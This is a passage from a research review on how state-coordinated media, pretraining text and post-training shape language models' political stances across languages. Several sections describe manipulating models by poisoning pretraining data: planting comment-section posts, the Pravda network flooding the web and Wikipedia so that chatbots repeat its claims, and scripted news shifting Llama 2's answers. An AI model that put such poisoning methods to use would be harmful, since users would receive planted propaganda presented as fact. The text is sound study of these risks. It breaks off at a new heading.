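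Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the official wording had spread to other websites, so a developer who blocked the state's own outlets would still collect much of it. This probably explains why Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They counted pages in FineWeb-2 by web address and found that state outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese ones.

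State outlets matter more in languages with little other text online. Li and colleagues found that outlets owned or funded by a government supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and that roughly 60% of those pages came from outlets without editorial independence. In English, state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025, but the government-controlled share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of that rise, from about 60%, happened mainly because independent public broadcasters had begun to refuse crawlers. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and it counts American broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

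A page that overlaps with the official wording doesn't necessarily endorse it, since a foreign newspaper may quote a script to criticise it. Overlap also can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on such pages, because neither company publishes its training data.

To get around this secrecy, Waight and colleagues relied on the fact that models can sometimes recite text they have seen many times. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length, which allows up to seven changes for an ending of 20 characters.

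The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. The state-coordinated phrases were also less predictable, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers had chosen the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise, so the percentages don't show how much state-coordinated text the companies used to train them. A model that has memorised a government's slogans may also still describe that government critically.

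### Training a model on scripted news

Ideally, researchers would train a large commercial model twice, once with state-coordinated text and once without, but that would be far too expensive for a university. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta. They used the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese, and probably almost no Chinese state media.

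The researchers made three versions of Llama 2, each trained on up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents. One was trained on scripted news, one on unscripted news in state-controlled media, and one on random Chinese web pages that didn't match the state-coordinated collections. All three then got the same fine-tuning in English so that they could answer questions. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether that version's answer or the original Llama 2's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

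The unscripted news serves as a comparison because a model trained on scripted articles could change for reasons unrelated to the scripts, such as learning more Chinese or more about party congresses. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled media and resembled the scripted ones in topic, year and length. If the model trained on scripted articles still shifts further than the one trained on unscripted articles, the most likely reason is the wording the government dictated. This comparison is demanding because it counts only the effect of a script beyond the ordinary slant of a controlled press.

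After just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made it more favourable, but by less. The difference is clear in the answers to one question after the full 64,000 documents:

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, and the central government holds the power |
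| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid that separates the party from the government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy" |

This study is the only one of the six that changed the training text and observed the result, so it provides the best evidence of cause. Its training method is also the least like the way companies build chatbots. The researchers added the scripted articles at the very end of pretraining, and models are more strongly affected by what they have learned recently. Commercial models also get much longer post-training, which could remove some of the slant. The researchers repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but both differences from commercial training remained.

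*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a weaker effect in large chat models. The team mixed small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the pretraining data of several small models, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples. About 40% of the learned preference survived fine-tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% did in one with 709 million. Commercial models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far, or whether fine-tuning changes a model's description of a government as easily as its preference for a company.

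The scripted articles in the Llama 2 experiment were in simplified Chinese, but they also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. If a commercial model has learned from the same kind of text, its answers should therefore be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

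### The same questions in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, in a preregistered study with nine human raters. They asked the model the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that raters saw each pair in one language and could not tell which answer had originally been in Chinese. The raters chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

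They then had language models compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model in each family. These percentages measure only how often one answer was more favourable than the other, so a small difference in tone counts as much as a denial that China is an autocracy.

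To check that this matters in real use, the researchers took 822 user questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model they tested again gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese. They estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In nearly half of a small sample of these, the user asked the model to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, so official phrasing could end up in text that people hand in under their own names. But WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access, so they may not be typical. The study also didn't test whether the models' answers changed anyone's mind.

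#### Patriotism without a script

Even without state media, a model could describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Chinese people may think better of their government than foreigners do for other reasons, and English-language coverage of China could be unusually hostile. A model trained on text in both languages would then reproduce that difference. A chat model might also infer from a question in Chinese that the user lives in China, and adjust its tone.

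Training on random Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to the government, which suggests that general sentiment explains part of the effect. But scripted news had a larger effect than either comparison text, so sentiment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The commercial models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese in 53.5 to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country, while their answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. National pride can't easily explain more favourable answers about North Korea. Friendly official coverage could, although ordinary Chinese writers may have absorbed the same attitudes from the news.

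Official text may not be clearly separable from the rest. Censors delete criticism as well as promote praise, so the posts that remain online are more favourable to the state than what people would write if they were free to. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, makes this argument about Russia. Russian law punishes public statements about LGBT rights that depart from the state's position, so the model's developers expected Russian web text on the subject to reflect legal suppression rather than a real consensus, and they filtered it. On this view, private citizens' text also carries some of the state's influence, and the random web pages in the Llama 2 experiment were not a neutral baseline.

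Waight and colleagues lacked the articles needed for a more informative comparison, which would train one model on mainland news and another on Chinese-language news about the same events from Taiwan or Chinese communities abroad. If both models became equally favourable, the language and its speakers would explain the gap, but control of the press would be the better explanation if only the model trained on mainland news did.

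### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the press causes the gap, other countries that control the press should show the same gap, and countries with a free press should not. Waight and colleagues tested this in countries that are home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Most of the Turkmen or Vietnamese text a model is trained on comes from a single country and was published under its media rules. Spanish text comes from Spain, Mexico, Argentina and many other places, so Cuba's newspapers have little influence on what a model writes about Cuba in Spanish. The 70% requirement excludes most countries that use English, Arabic or Spanish, so the result may not hold for them.

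The researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the gap between the two answers with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favorable one. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or those in the national language were more critical. The researchers link this to earlier findings that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative news.

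Several checks make a statistical accident less likely. If models were just blander or more polite in Turkmen than in English, their answers about foreign countries should also be kinder in Turkmen. For questions about the United States and China, the researchers generally found no link between press freedom and how favourable the answers were, although answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom did favour China somewhat. The pattern also held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese. Other measures of censorship and media freedom, from the V-Dem project on democracy, gave similar results.

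The comparison still can't establish cause. Countries with a controlled press also tend to differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how people speak about authority. With only 37 countries, it is hard to separate these factors. The index also covers more than state control of the news, such as the safety of journalists. It puts India, which has a huge private press, in its lowest category along with Turkmenistan.

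In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues concluded that public health agencies can influence models in the same way, so the mechanism need not involve authoritarian governments. They expect any institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers in other countries. Uyghur and Belarusian would be obvious languages to study, because so much of their web text comes from state outlets.

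*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of models' answers about the war in Ukraine changes with the language of the question, in a way that resembles wider political divisions between countries. The paper suggests state media as a possible reason but does not trace any narrative to training text.

### Model judges and newer models

Apart from the human ratings of GPT-3.5, every measure of favourability in the paper comes from a model judge. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, and a judge might share the slant of the answers it rates. The risk is limited because the judge only has to pick the more positive of two answers, not the correct one. GPT-4o also gave similar verdicts to Claude Opus on the Claude answers. When the researchers used a sample of human labels to correct the Chinese–English comparison,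 the results barely changed. The risk is greater in the 37-country comparison, because GPT-4o translated the questions and answers as well as judging many of the answers, and the human checks covered only Chinese and English.

The age of the models is a more obvious weakness. Waight and colleagues ran their tests between late 2023 and early 2025, and companies had retired nearly all the models by the time the paper came out. The researchers therefore reran much of the work on newer models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. In *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, they report that every commercial model they tested is still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, gives a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and how favourable the answers are in the national language.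 That is very strong for social science, and in a simple linear model press freedom would account for 79% of the variation between countries.

The rerun improved on the original paper by having a panel of six models judge most of the answers. The researchers also dropped any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original paper had let the judges compare refusals with real answers. According to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so DeepSeek's results come from a much more selective set of questions.

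Newer models also completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory, as one would expect of larger models, but the researchers had also changed the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that they told the newer models to continue the text without comment, an instruction the older models never got. They also began counting a phrase that appeared anywhere in the reply, instead of only at its start. They applied this looser rule to the older models too, so it can't explain the whole increase, but it probably helps models that write longer replies.

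DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why a gap between languages can mislead. Its Chinese answers about China beat its English ones only 59% of the time, which makes it look more even-handed than Claude Opus was. In fact it praises China's political system in both languages. To compare models directly, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a method that also serves to rank chess players. It gives each combination of model and language a strength *s*, so that the chance that *i*'s answer is more favourable than *j*'s is

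*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages on questions about China. Its strength was about 40 times that of the average model, so it would beat an average opponent about 40 times in 41. *Cross-Model Audit* describes the method, which puts all the models and both languages on one scale. The developer's own training and China's rules for AI companies are likely to matter more here than the web text, and a test that compares only languages would miss their effects.

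The rerun shows that the pattern has lasted through several generations of models. It adds no evidence about the cause, because the researchers have no more access to GPT-5.5's training data than they had to GPT-3.5's.

### Russia's Pravda network

A government's control of the news can affect a model's answers even if the government didn't have language models in mind. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence the models, though they expect governments to try. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes Russia has already started.

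In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit that asked leading chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites linked to Moscow that had put out some 3.6 million articles. The chatbots accepted the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with falsehoods so that they would end up in training data or in the search results that chatbots use.

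Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also accused it of grouping answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it. That last criticism is hard to reconcile with the published breakdown, which counts the two separately.

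They ran their own test in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the site to support the false claim.

Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. A chatbot can find plenty of reliable coverage of broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reputable outlets have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever other outlets have published.

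The choice of questions explains much of the difference between 33.5% and 5%. NewsGuard asked only about claims from the network. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's questions and added eight of their own, including three about well-known claims that the press had already debunked. Their figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would encounter, though 13 questions are very few for calculating a percentage.

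Alyukov and colleagues' explanation doesn't rule out NewsGuard's. Planted articles would have the greatest effect where no other coverage competes with them, so successful grooming could produce the pattern they found. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at such gaps, but they doubt that this one does, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media have covered the subject. Their argument about the network's strategy is reasonable, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without aiming at them.

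Both explanations may have more to do with search than with training. The chatbots in the 2025 test could search the web, so they could cite a Pravda article without having been trained on it. According to *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the think tank FDD, search favours state media because it is free to read, while many prominent Western outlets charge readers and block AI crawlers. Search results can also change the answer. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most of all when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners. A company can fix this by changing which sites its chatbot searches, but a slant learned in pretraining is much harder to remove.

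Planting text in training data appears feasible. Graf and colleagues simulated posts in the comment sections of ordinary websites and estimated that such posts could reach 0.13% of the documents in a typical web collection, about twice Wikipedia's share. Planted claims could also enter through Wikipedia itself, which most developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as sources. To find out whether the network's claims have reached the models themselves, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off.

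## Whether the values come from pretraining or from post-training

The Llama 2 experiment with scripted Chinese news showed that extra pretraining text can change a model's answers, but the chatbots people use also go through long post-training. Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about which stage matters more. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that models' stances on public policy closely match the political text in their training data, and that most of this match is already present in base models. Bladon and Bent found that most base models were close to neutral between rival countries, and that a preference for one side appeared in post-training.

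### Political text and political answers

Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which are openly released models with separate training collections. A political lean that all three share therefore can't come from one common dataset, but it could come from the English-language web, which all the collections draw on. The researchers randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining collection and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out code and mathematics. They removed text that wasn't in English, then used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers both centrist text and text unrelated to politics.

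| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 64% of the documents with a political lean in OLMo 3's main pretraining collection leaned left. In the fine-tuning set, 86% did, although that set contained less political text overall.

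The classifier's labels are far from perfect. On American news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may undercount text on the left. It could also overcount such text, because about 94% of the main OLMo 3 sample was neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of those neutral documents as left-leaning, they would make up about a quarter of its left-leaning total. As a check that didn't rely on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from news outlets with a known political leaning. They found more from the left in all three pretraining collections where they could do this.

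To compare the text with the models' answers, they used eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state, protecting the environment and restricting migration. Another language model marked which documents supported or opposed each policy. If *S* documents support it and *O* oppose it, the stance of the text is

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 200/400, or 0.5. To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always took the same side of a policy would score 1 or −1.

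The political views in the datasets' text and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairings. Both tended to favour the welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and to oppose restrictions on migration. Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, had the lowest correlation, 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant.

Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon 2 the correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The seven pairings are also much weaker evidence than seven separate confirmations would be, because the stances in the four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model that matched one collection would match the others almost as well, so we can't tell from the correlation whether Falcon 2 got its stances from its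 own pretraining text or from something else with the same lean. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative rather than causal.

The better evidence for pretraining comes from successive versions of OLMo 3. The base model's stances already leaned the same way as those of the later versions, but less strongly. The fine-tuning text was significantly more one-sided than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, which would help explain why the stances got stronger.

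### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three came from Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). The test used short stories about a dispute between two countries. In one story, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, and the other shoots it down. The model had to answer A or B to say which country had acted more justifiably.

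A model might favour whichever country appears first in the story, or whichever one is defending itself. To cancel out these effects, the researchers used versions of the stories with the roles swapped and presented each pair of countries in both orders. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 of the 79 stories where reversing the question usually reversed the preference.

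They measured favour towards China in log-odds:

log-odds = log *P*(China) − log *P*(other country)

Zero means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which in odds is e^−0.15, or 0.86 to 1, and not significantly different from even. The chat version scored +2.91, and e^2.91 is about 18, so the odds were 18 to 1 in China's favour, a probability of 95%. The whole shift was 3.06, which multiplied the odds by e^3.06, or about 21. (Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the end point.)

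Qwen's preference was hard to remove. When a system prompt told the chat model to answer as neutrally as possible, the odds on the "more justifiable" question fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. The preference also extended to invented countries, with Qwen favouring "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a 2026 paper, also suggests a post-training origin, based on models' internal activity rather than their answers. It describes training Qwen 2.5's base model to reproduce the chat model's internal activity on harmless text. The trained model then imitated the chat model successfully on other subjects, but not on politically sensitive ones about China. This is consistent with a change made in post-training, though it can't show whether Alibaba intended it.

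The other Chinese models make a much weaker case:

| Developer | Base model | Chat model | Final odds for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 01.AI (Yi) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.5 to 1 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. GLM's base model was far from neutral, and GLM moved towards China by becoming nearly neutral, though the base model may already have learned from instruction data. Yi moved away from China, contrary to the prediction. All three Western models also moved away from China, as predicted, so six of the seven developers fit the prediction. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur with probability 2 × (7 + 1)/2⁷, or 0.125. A test that also counted the size of the shifts gave a *p*-value of 0.032, but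 it too used only seven models, all of them small.

The test's format may also matter. When Bladon and Bent let the chat models reason for a sentence or two before answering, Qwen's log-odds fell to +0.84, and the model chose China's rivals almost as often as China.

#### Whether the base models were really neutral

A base model may have a lean that this kind of question doesn't bring out. Mistral's base model gave the answers A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its preference between them means very little. Qwen's gave them 99.8%, which makes its neutral result more convincing. But a model that picked letters without much regard for the story would also come out neutral once the researchers averaged the two answer orders.

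Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a way to get usable answers from base models, which seldom reply "yes" or "no" to a question without examples. They showed each model 60 survey questions with the answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, then asked it to predict that member's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 members and compared the average prediction with the real answers.

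Base models did lean on this test. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated politicians' agreement with the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time by 21 percentage points, while the chat version underestimated it by 26.5. Over seven questions, the average size of the error was 9.2 points before post-training and 9.4 after. The method works on both base and chat models, although predicting a politician's answer is not the same as giving one's own. Nobody seems to have tried the method on disputes between countries.

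#### Results in Chinese and French

Five of the seven chat models favoured China more when the stories were in Chinese than when they were in English. That could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45), and Qwen favoured China less, dropping from +2.91 to +1.92. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. Post-training can't explain that unless some of these base models had already seen instruction data. The pretraining text is a possible explanation, and the effect resembles the one Waight and colleagues found in commercial chatbots. So even in Bladon and Bent's own results, some of the lean probably comes from the pretraining text.

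Mistral's chat model, the only French one, shifted most in France's favour between English and French. The odds were about 4 to 1 against France in English and about 1.6 to 1 in its favour in French. However, in English the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Five of the other six chat models also became more favourable to France in French, so the language itself must account for some of the change.

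### How ratings become a training signal

Bladon and Bent blame "the humans" in their paper's title, but their study contains no data about raters. Following a single judgment through preference training can help show how a rater's taste could reach a model.

A rater sees two answers, A and B, to the same question and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model adapted to give each answer a score *r*. The scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one Waight and colleagues used to rank models by favourability. Here each answer's strength is e^*r*, which gives

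*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, but the data doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If raters pick the answer that supports a carbon tax 73 times in 100, its score will be about 1 higher, whether they liked its politics or its clear paragraphs.

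The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training, which for two answers comes to

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where β sets how much the scores count. Suppose the starting model gives answer A with a probability of 80% and B with 20%, and raters prefer B. With β = 1 and a gap of 1, the new split is about 60 to 40, and A is still the more likely answer. With a gap of 3 it is 17 to 83. In log-odds, the new preference is simply the old one plus the gap multiplied by β. The starting model's lean therefore always remains in the sum, and the ratings decide whether it is large enough to matter. DPO, the method that OLMo 3's developers used,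 skips the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers.

Very little is public about who rates answers for the big chatbots, so the effect of raters' nationality or politics is mostly guesswork. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Drifts* that widely used open preference datasets often consist of answers that one model wrote and another scored. Human preferences can still reach a model indirectly. A developer who fine-tunes on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, trains the new model to imitate GPT-3.5, so it picks up some of the preferences of the people who rated answers for OpenAI.

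### Fine-tuning against preference training

Bhatia and colleagues tried to find when in post-training a model's stances change. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these estimates and agreed with 92%.

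Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca made it no more neutral but raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach a position on immigration, but their example answers had the same tendencies. On the topics in the test, 72.3% of the WildChat sample was neutral and 67% of the Alpaca sample was supportive.

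The researchers then applied preference training to the fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets and three methods. They concluded that this changed stances little or not at all, which slightly overstates their results. Most of the changes they list for one dataset were 0.11 or less, but on climate change two of the methods raised the probability of support by 0.20 and 0.27, larger changes than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

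They plausibly attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. Comparing them therefore gives the model almost no information about which side to take. To test this, they made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two answers that took opposite sides. On this dataset, DPO strongly reinforced a stance that the fine-tuned model already leaned towards, and moved the model part of the way towards a stance that it didn't lean towards. PPO, which explicitly penalises moving away from the fine-tuned model, still changed almost nothing.

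Research on OLMo 3 supports the idea that the content of the comparisons matters more than the training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that in one version, a preference for harmless options was flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at DPO. Another version, trained for reasoning, went through the same stages without a jump. Its DPO data compared strong and weak reasoning, while the first version's compared chat answers.

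DPO can also undo some of what fine-tuning did. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that values related to safety became more prominent in OLMo 3 during supervised fine-tuning and less prominent during DPO. A longer account of the work, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, adds that the last stage, reinforcement learning, changed little, probably because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. It also warns that a general tendency to refuse can be mistaken for several separate values. For example, a model that declines more requests will seem to care more about privacy, copyright and child safety.

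Some evidence also comes from commercial models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. On safety tests, they behaved much like the finished products, which had gone through every training stage. The tests didn't cover politics, and the team warns against applying the result to other companies' models.

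### Reward models that leaned left

By 2024, researchers had found that chat models tended to give left-leaning answers to political tests, while their base versions were further to the right. This suggested that something in post-training had moved the models left. One possibility was that raters preferred left-leaning answers. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out by training reward models on facts instead of people's preferences.

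Researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, which covered science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and everyday facts. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. Larger models usually had a stronger lean.

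The results by topic don't fit very well with the idea that models trained to reward truth favour left-leaning statements because more of them agree with the evidence. By the paper's regression estimates, the lean to the left was over three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, although the climate dispute is much more about facts. On the death penalty and taxes, the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

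Before training, Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found in the datasets, at most about 2% of any one, so that it wouldn't cause the lean. They also tested whether style could explain it, since false statements might share some feature with right-leaning ones, such as more negative words. A simple model that used only short runs of words reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, which other language models had written, but not for the other three datasets. It is harder to rule out that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, phrased one side's more like facts.

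Christian and colleagues offer another explanation, that the reward model had the lean before anyone trained it on facts. A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of that model's associations. They describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different language models. When asked to score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest.

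Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, then trained their own reward models to see how long it would last. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Bringing the two close together took about 100,000 comparisons, and even that many didn't close the gap with models built on Qwen. They present this as an answer to the question Fulay and colleagues left open. The answer is plausible, but Christian and colleagues measured words such as "success" and "friendship", not political stances. Llama and Gemma also both come from American companies, so the difference between them probably doesn't come from the society that produced them.

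If they are right, the effects of pretraining and post-training are hard to separate even in principle, because the ratings pass through a reward model whose political lean comes partly from pretraining.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Ceron and colleagues tested different models from Bladon and Bent, and the two studies measured different things. Ceron and colleagues measured how closely a model's stances correlate with its training text, which ignores the size of the stances, while Bladon and Bent measured their strength directly. Suppose a base model scores 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three issues, and its chat version scores 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3. Both have the same correlation with the training text, although post-training tripled every stance. In OLMo 3, the correlation rose only from 0.91 in the base model to 0.96 after fine-tuning, but post-training could still have had a large effect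 on the strength of its stances.

The two findings also concern different subjects. Web text is full of opinions on welfare and the environment, and they lean the same way in every collection that Ceron and colleagues sampled. It contains far less about who would be at fault in an imaginary airspace dispute between China and Indonesia, and its coverage of China ranges from official praise to hostile foreign reporting. A base model could easily be nearly neutral on such a question, and a modest amount of post-training would then determine its answer. Both findings can therefore be true. Pretraining may set the direction of a model's stances on domestic policy, and post-training may determine which country it favours.

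*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes a base model that takes different political sides on different prompts. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "be a disaster for the American people". Given "Abortion access in America should be", it continued "a right, not a privilege". Averaging over many prompts could make such a model look neutral even though it is partisan in both directions. The chat version answered both prompts with balanced summaries. Tam found that the direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text was still there after post-training, but the activity varied much less along it. Tam also argues that forced-choice tests can mislead about chat models, because they rule out the balanced answer the model would normally give.

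For other kinds of values, the evidence for pretraining is stronger. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models for social stereotypes. In a small OLMo 2 model, most of the stereotyping appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model learned to produce fluent language, and post-training changed it only slightly. The model also tended to prefer the stereotypes whose words appeared together most often in its training text. This fits the earlier finding that chat models speak well of Black people when a prompt names them but still judge speakers of African American English harshly. However, Yahia and colleagues measured the probability of stereotyped sentences, and a chat model may never write the sentences to which it assigns a high probability.

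Some kinds of post-training can weaken values learned in pretraining. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment with models that had learned compassion for animals from text added late in pretraining. Later training to be helpful weakened this compassion, but training on code did not.

#### An experiment that would separate the two

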